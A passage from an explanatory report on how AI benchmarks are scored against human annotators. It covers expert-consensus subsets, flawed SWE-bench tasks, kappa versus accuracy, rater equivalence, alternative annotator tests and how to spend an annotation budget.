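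Keeping only the items on which experts agree may also remove some kinds of items more than others. Borgohain and Mariathas compared HealthBench cases by the kind of uncertainty that physicians had found in the user's question. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases with reducible uncertainty, such as when the user had left out important information. They split on only 13.4% of cases with purely medical uncertainty and 13.2% of cases with none. At these rates, if the benchmark dropped every split case, nearly 60% of the dropped cases would involve reducible uncertainty, although such cases make up only 40% of the data. The benchmark would then be a weaker test of whether a model requests more information when needed.

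Keeping only the items on which experts agree is also more likely to remove borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. This pattern arises partly because they measured an answer's quality by how many physicians approved of it, but a smaller effect remained when they left the case in question out of the quality measure. The borderline answers may be the most useful part of the test for someone choosing between two good health assistants.

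Minority views also become rarer in the labels. In an earlier example, 30% of people preferred dense layouts, and that preference won the vote in 22% of panels of three. It would win in only 7% of unanimous panels.

### Why an error on an undisputed item matters

When a model contradicts a two-to-one label, it may be agreeing with a reasonable minority. That explanation is much weaker when every expert gave the same answer. If 4% of a benchmark's unanimous labels are wrong and a model contradicts 20% of all the unanimous labels, the model is wrong on at least 16% of the items, even if it answers every mislabeled item correctly.

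HealthBench shows how useful such errors can be. For urgent situations in the consensus subset, OpenAI reports error rates of 20.6% for GPT-4o, 18.5% for o1 and 0.4% for GPT-5-thinking. The overall consensus scores of 88.7%, 91.5% and 95.7% understate how serious these differences are. Physicians split on 25.8% of verdicts about emergency referrals, so some of GPT-4o's errors may be disputable. But ambiguity can't easily explain why GPT-5-thinking made so few errors under the same criteria.

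A strong-agreement subset therefore works well as a minimum standard. A low score is a good reason to distrust a model, but a high score does not show how the model handles harder cases. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend reporting results separately for consensus and contested cases, which would help show whether a model is generally capable or merely sides with one group of physicians.

### SWE-bench Verified: experts approved flawed tasks

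An error on an undisputed item counts clearly against a model only if the item is sound. Experts approved many unsound items for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. Hidden tests give a definite result on whether each fix works, but people had to judge whether each task was fair.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe rating, so a 2 or 3 from any one developer removed the task. Together with checks for other major problems, this removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

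GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new tasks were easier. Developers had estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with less than 10% of the new set. But scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates, as we would expect if the filter had removed many impossible tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed, and gave the three reviews as its main reason.

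In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a much higher figure. Reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The audit covered tasks that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they found. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound.

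The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that passed only solutions written in a particular way. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. Another 18.8% had tests for features that weren't in the description.

A task entered SWE-bench Verified when none of three developers reported a serious problem. This is the weaker kind of unanimity, because a flawed task can pass if all three miss the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that 68% of the original tasks were flawed, and that each developer independently noticed 60% of the flawed tasks and wrongly rejected 5% of the sound ones. About 32% of all tasks would pass, close to the actual share, and about one in seven of those would be flawed. The real proportion of flawed tasks among those that passed could be higher if some flaws were hard for all three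 developers to see.

The later audit had better evidence because it could start from tasks that a strong model kept failing. This approach is good at finding tests that reject correct solutions, but it would miss many tests that accept incorrect ones, since models tend to pass those.

The developers' reviews also could not prevent models from learning the answers. SWE-bench uses public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development, so it stopped reporting them and advised other model developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench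 Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the public set, while a separate review led by AI agents identified 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

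## How should a model's score be compared with human agreement?

Papers on subjective benchmarks often print a model's accuracy or F1 next to the annotators' kappa, and readers may compare the two even though they are on different scales. Accuracy includes matches that would happen by chance, which kappa corrects for. When two labels are equally common, annotators with a kappa of 0.25 agree on 62.5% of items. A model that matches each annotator as often as they match each other has an accuracy of 62.5%, which looks much better than 0.25 even though the model and the people did equally well.

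Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi (2025), in *Underperformance or Pluralism*, give an example from research on moral values in Reddit text. OpenAI's GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.55 and the annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, so nobody could tell from these figures whether the model had done well. Bulla and colleagues therefore designed a measure called F1-kappa that works for both. It takes each annotator in turn, calculates their F1 against the average of the other annotators' labels, and corrects for the F1 expected by chance, $\hat{F}_1$, in the same way as Fleiss' kappa:

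$$F_1\text{-}\kappa = \frac{F_1 - \hat{F}_1}{1 - \hat{F}_1}$$

To score a model, researchers replace the held-out annotator's labels with the model's. GPT-4 scored 0.48 and the annotators 0.43. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.02 for values related to authority and by up to 0.15 for those related to purity. The two scores measure the same thing, although the comparison slightly favours GPT-4 because Bulla and colleagues used its best set-up from an earlier study.

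### One model, several scores

A score also depends on the reference label. Take the equal-accuracy model with a kappa of 0.25, where each annotator is right 75% of the time. Suppose a model is also right 75% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs. If the model is right with probability $q$ and the reference label with probability $r$, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

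$$\text{score} = qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

| Reference | Model that is right 75% of the time | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 62.5% | 75% |
| Majority of three | 67% | 84% |
| Unanimous labels of three | 73% | 96% |
| True label | 75% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, and only the quality of the labels changes.

The right-hand column gives the ceiling for each reference. Even a perfect model loses a point whenever the label is wrong. Against a majority of three, a coin toss would score 50% and a perfect model 84%, so the model's 67% is halfway between them. Its score is also halfway between chance and the ceiling in every other row. On kappa's scale, the ceiling against a single annotator is the square root of the annotators' own kappa, or 0.5 in this example.

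Running the formula backwards gives a model's true accuracy only if the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two models with different accuracies get the same score. The labels are right 90% of the time, so a model that is always right scores 90% against them. A model that is right only 80% of the time also scores 90% if it repeats every mistake in the labels and makes further mistakes on another 10% of items.

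On a matter of taste, there is no true label, so the ceiling is instead the highest possible score against individual people, which a model reaches by always giving the more popular answer. For the app screens in DesignPref, this ceiling is between 64% and 77%. A model that matched individual designers 64% of the time could be close to the ceiling or well below it, and the pairwise agreement of 62.4% isn't enough to tell which.

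### Beating human agreement without being better than people

The most common way to make a model look better than people is to score it against the majority label and compare the result with agreement between two individuals. In the example, the model would agree with the majority 67% of the time and two people would agree with each other 62.5% of the time, although the model and each person are right equally often. Resnick and colleagues warn against this comparison.

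This effect could explain why models agreed 0.08 more with the human majority than with individual coders in the study of political texts. The equal-accuracy model predicts a rise of about this size, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.34, without any change in the model being scored. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared agreement on the same basis across 14 tasks and found that recent models agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other. Models also agreed more with people on tasks where people agreed more with each other. Models disagreed with each other mostly on the texts that split the human coders, and a clearer codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models. For these tasks, a disagreement with one coder is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake.

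The error can also go the other way. If researchers score each annotator against a majority of three that includes that annotator's own vote, the annotators in the example will match it 81% of the time, while the equally accurate model still matches it only 67% of the time. Fair comparisons therefore hold out one annotator at a time.

Even in a fair comparison, a model can score above human agreement just by always choosing the majority's answer. Suppose that in every pair of screens, 60% of designers prefer the first. Two randomly chosen designers will agree 52% of the time, but a model that always picks the first screen will agree with a randomly chosen designer 60% of the time. If annotators share a mistake, a model that has learned it will also score higher than one that hasn't.

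A model may score higher than one annotator but lower than a small group. In the kappa 0.25 example, one annotator matches a new annotator's label 62.5% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators matches it 67% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time falls between them, at 65%.

### Scoring people and models against the same annotators

Resnick and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with one annotator's labels at a time and averaging the scores. They prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model's answer would match a randomly chosen person's, whereas using majority-vote labels can distort the estimate. Suppose that, for any given slide, 60% of people would call it cluttered. A model that always answers "cluttered" would match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but it would score 73% against the majority vote of nine annotators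 and nearly 100% against that of a very large panel.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose half of the items are clear, with 95% of people agreeing on each, and the other half are close, with 55% agreeing. Model A gives the majority answer on all of the clear items and 40% of the close ones. Model B gives it on 80% of the clear items and 70% of the close ones.

| | Against the majority of a very large panel | Against individual people |
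|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 72% |
| Model B | 75% | 64.5% |

Model B scores higher against majority-vote labels because a 55–45 item counts as much as a 95–5 item. But model A's answers match more people's judgments, since a wrong answer on a close item still matches almost half of them.

According to Resnick and colleagues, whether it is better to score a model against individual annotators depends on whether each item has an objectively correct answer, and on whether a mistake on an obvious item does more harm than one on a borderline item. If there is a correct answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, they recommend finding that answer for at least some items, as when a biopsy settles a disagreement between radiologists. They prove that when nobody can find the answer, no panel size is guaranteed to give the right score, and a panel of three can sometimes rank two models wrongly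 when a single annotator would rank them correctly.

For slides, scoring a model against individual annotators seems reasonable even when a flaw is fairly objective. Whether one element covers another has a correct answer, but missing a hidden headline is worse than missing a slight overlap. However, this method counts careless ticks as real opinions. Resnick and colleagues assume that each label reflects what the annotator thinks, and acknowledge that the estimate can be biased when labels don't.

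#### Rater equivalence

Scoring a model against individual annotators also lets us express its performance as a number of people. Resnick and colleagues call this number the model's rater equivalence. It is the size of the smallest panel whose combined answer predicts another annotator's label as well as the model does. To find it, they repeatedly draw panels of one, two, three or more annotators from the data and score each panel and the model against the same held-out annotators.

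In the example with a kappa of 0.25, one annotator scores 62.5%, a majority of three scores 67% and a majority of five scores 70%. Two annotators also score 62.5% if a coin toss breaks their ties. The model that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, about the same as a panel with three annotators on about half of the items and two on the rest, or about 2.5 annotators on average.

Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three older systems. A 2017 classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 4.2 annotators, or 7.6 after they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people reported an attack. Its developers had scored it against the majority label of ten annotators and rated it as equivalent to between three and five people. A classifier of news credibility was equivalent to only 0.48 annotators, so having one person label half of the stories would have been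 more informative. The third system was Reddit's voting, which they used to predict which of two images a person would prefer. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the votes were equivalent to only 2.4 annotators.

These values depend on how the panel's votes are turned into a prediction. Resnick and colleagues used a Bayesian method that learns from the other items. If two positive votes and one negative vote were followed by another positive vote 90% of the time in those items, the method predicts a 90% chance that the next vote will be positive. When they used the plain share of votes instead, Reddit's value rose from 2.4 to 11.4, because a single vote produces a prediction of 0% or 100% and their scoring rule heavily penalises confident mistakes. A poor way of combining people's votes therefore makes the model look better than it is.

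### The alternative annotator test

Rater equivalence doesn't decide whether a model is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this decision into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The procedure sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the others. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats annotator $j$ if the data show that

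$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the lower cost of using a model. The procedure repeats the test for every annotator, corrects for multiple testing, and passes the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results also varied within datasets. For images of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features, such as the number of colours, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An overall pass on a design benchmark could similarly hide failures on particular flaws.

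The margin largely determines the result. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly all the models failed when the margin was below 0.05 and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing experts saves more money. This makes the test easier to pass against experts, which is reasonable for deciding whether to cut costs but not for claiming that the model has matched expert judgement.

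A margin of 0.2 can be far too generous when people often disagree. In the kappa 0.25 example with three annotators, a model that tosses a coin does at least as well as a given annotator on 78% of items, because so many items are ties. The annotator does at least as well as the coin on 91%, a gap of 0.125. With 500 items, the coin would therefore usually pass at a margin of 0.2, but it would fail at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues expect strong disagreement to make passing harder, but this holds mainly for small samples, where the results vary too much to be conclusive.

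#### A version for changing panels

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rules out datasets like SlideAudit. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel. It repeats this on many random samples of items. The model passes if the results show that it increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%.

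Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 35% of the 201 combinations of a model and a dataset passed with the default prompt, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. One set of photographs had known labels, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

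The 10% margin still allows a noticeable loss of accuracy, because only one label in three changes. With a kappa of 0.25 and annotators who are right 75% of the time, a model that is right only about 64% of the time could pass given enough items, though a coin flip would fail. Omar and colleagues found that random answers began to pass only when human agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2.

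The test also favours majority views. In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel. For studies of differing views, Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately or failing any model that makes the panel agree too much.

### Equivalence testing for design sketches

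In *AI Judges in Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues used a related approach for engineering sketches, which experts rate on qualities such as creativity and drawing quality. They argue that a high correlation doesn't show that a model can stand in for an expert. A judge that rates every sketch two points higher than the expert correlates perfectly with the expert but can't be relied on to decide which sketches meet a fixed standard.

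Equivalence testing can show whether a model's ratings are close enough to human ratings on average. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small study can fail to detect a large difference. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the largest difference they would accept, then run two one-sided tests to show that the true difference is neither above this limit nor below its negative. Suppose the limit is half a point on a six-point scale. If the 90% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.2 to 0.4, the ratings are equivalent on average. If it runs from −0.4 to 0.6, the difference is not significant, but equivalence remains unproven because the interval extends past the limit.

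Equivalent averages are not enough either, since a judge could rate good sketches too low and bad ones too high by the same amount. Edwards and colleagues therefore also compared agreement, the size of errors, differences between groups of raters, rank correlation, and whether the judge and the experts chose the same top sketches. The best judges used OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models and matched or beat two of three trained novices on every measure. On creativity and drawing quality, their errors were sometimes smaller and their correlations higher than those between two experts.

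Each prompt given to these judges included written descriptions of nine other designs with an expert's ratings, so part of the model's success may come from imitating how that expert used the scale. A second expert would not normally see those ratings. A fairer human baseline would be a second expert who had studied them.

### Two tests against individual experts

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) show in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* how much the choice of human baseline matters for images. They used 2,500 generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated from 0 to 7 for the intensity of 40 emotions. Most of their analysis covers the five emotions on which the experts agreed most. They scored 11 vision-language models against each expert separately, using quadratic-weighted kappa.

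| Compared with an individual expert | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models, ratings taken from their written answers | 0.425 |
| A second expert | 0.468 |
| Models, ratings taken from the probability of "yes" | 0.553 |
| Average of three other experts | 0.563 |

The models score below the second expert in the first row and above the expert in the third, although only the method of asking changed. In the first method, the models wrote out their ratings. In the second, they answered a yes-or-no question about each emotion, and Hallmen and colleagues used the probability they gave to "yes". A benchmark score can therefore be low because of how researchers read a model's answers.

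Under the second method, all 11 models predicted an expert's ratings better than a second expert did, but this comparison slightly favours the models. Hallmen and colleagues converted the models' probabilities to the 0–7 scale using the overall distribution of the experts' ratings, but made no such adjustment for a second expert who used the scale unusually. They did adjust the average of three experts in the same way as the models. In that comparison, the models averaged 0.543 against the experts' 0.563, and only one model scored higher than the experts.

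When people hardly agree with each other, we learn little from even a fair comparison. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) examined whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions written by AI systems. Two human annotators and five model judges classified 90 cases, using labels such as "answered" and "partially addressed". The two people had a kappa of only 0.17. The judges' kappas with the professional annotator ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so every judge agreed with the professional at least as well as the other person did.

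That result is no reason to trust the judges, because two people who agree this little can't provide a usable reference. Mao attributes the failure to the labelling scheme rather than the judges. The most advanced models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, more than three times the kappa between people, so someone who saw only the models' figure would have overestimated how reliable the labels were. Mao no longer treats the absolute rates as independent of who labelled the cases. The comparisons between question-writing systems are better supported, since three different judges ranked the systems in the same order. However, the judges could share a bias, as with the models' repeated hate speech labels.

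### How to spend an annotation budget

Many benchmarks are built to show which of two models is better. Their builders have a limited number of annotations, which they can spend on more items or on more annotators per item. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and another 75%, all mistakes are independent, the budget is 3,000 annotations, and the annotators' kappa is 0.25.

| Annotators per item | Items | Expected gap in score (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap divided by standard error |
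|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 333 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Larger panels make the labels more accurate and widen the gap, but having fewer items adds more noise than the better labels remove. But a builder with one label per item couldn't measure agreement, and would need a smaller set with several labels per item to do so. More annotators per item may also be the better choice if items are expensive.

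In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used real datasets as the basis for simulating answers from a pool of people and two models. One model's answers followed the same distribution as the people's, while the other's were slightly off. The researchers then checked how many items and answers per item a statistical test needed to detect that the first model was better. For many measures, even five to ten answers per item were too few. With a fixed total number of answers, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting fewer per item on more items.

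Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the best balance between items and annotators per item depends on what the benchmark tests. Adding items generally helps more when it tests whether a model matches the majority label, while adding annotators helps more when it tests whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion, as with soft labels. The usual one to five annotators per item were often too few, and reliable results frequently needed more than ten. With the right balance, about 1,000 annotations in total could be enough.

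When Manhattan distance is used to score a model's prediction of the spread of opinion, more items can't make up for too few annotators. Suppose each slide looks cluttered to 60% of designers, and one model correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 67%. With three annotators per slide, the average distance from the panel's shares is 0.46 for the correct model and 0.42 for the other, because three annotators often split two to one but can never produce a 60% share. The wrong model therefore scores better on average, however many slides there are. With 20 annotators per slide, the distances are 0.17 and 0.21, so the correct model scores better. Squared distance favours the correct share on average with any number of annotators, so the case for large panels depends partly on the measure.

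#### When the same person labels many items

The earlier simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. In practice, one strict annotator may label 50 slides and shift all those labels in the same direction, and having that person label more slides won't cancel the effect. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by resampling real annotators along with the items. They made one model worse by randomly changing 30% of its answers.

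The change mattered most for a dataset of toxic comments, in which the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. The number of annotations needed to detect the worse model by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For measures of the spread of opinion, the number needed rose two- to fivefold. For one of these measures, the average error in the predicted shares, the best number of annotators per comment rose from 9 to 20. Using one annotator per comment still required the fewest annotations for accuracy.

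The advice to add items when measuring accuracy did not hold for every dataset. In a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, detecting a difference in accuracy between two models took at least 5,000 annotations, with 40 people rating each conversation. When Pandita and colleagues changed only 20% of the worse model's answers, no budget up to 50,000 annotations was enough to detect the difference. A budget of 1,000 annotations may be enough to separate two very different models, but it could easily fail to separate two that are close on a leaderboard.
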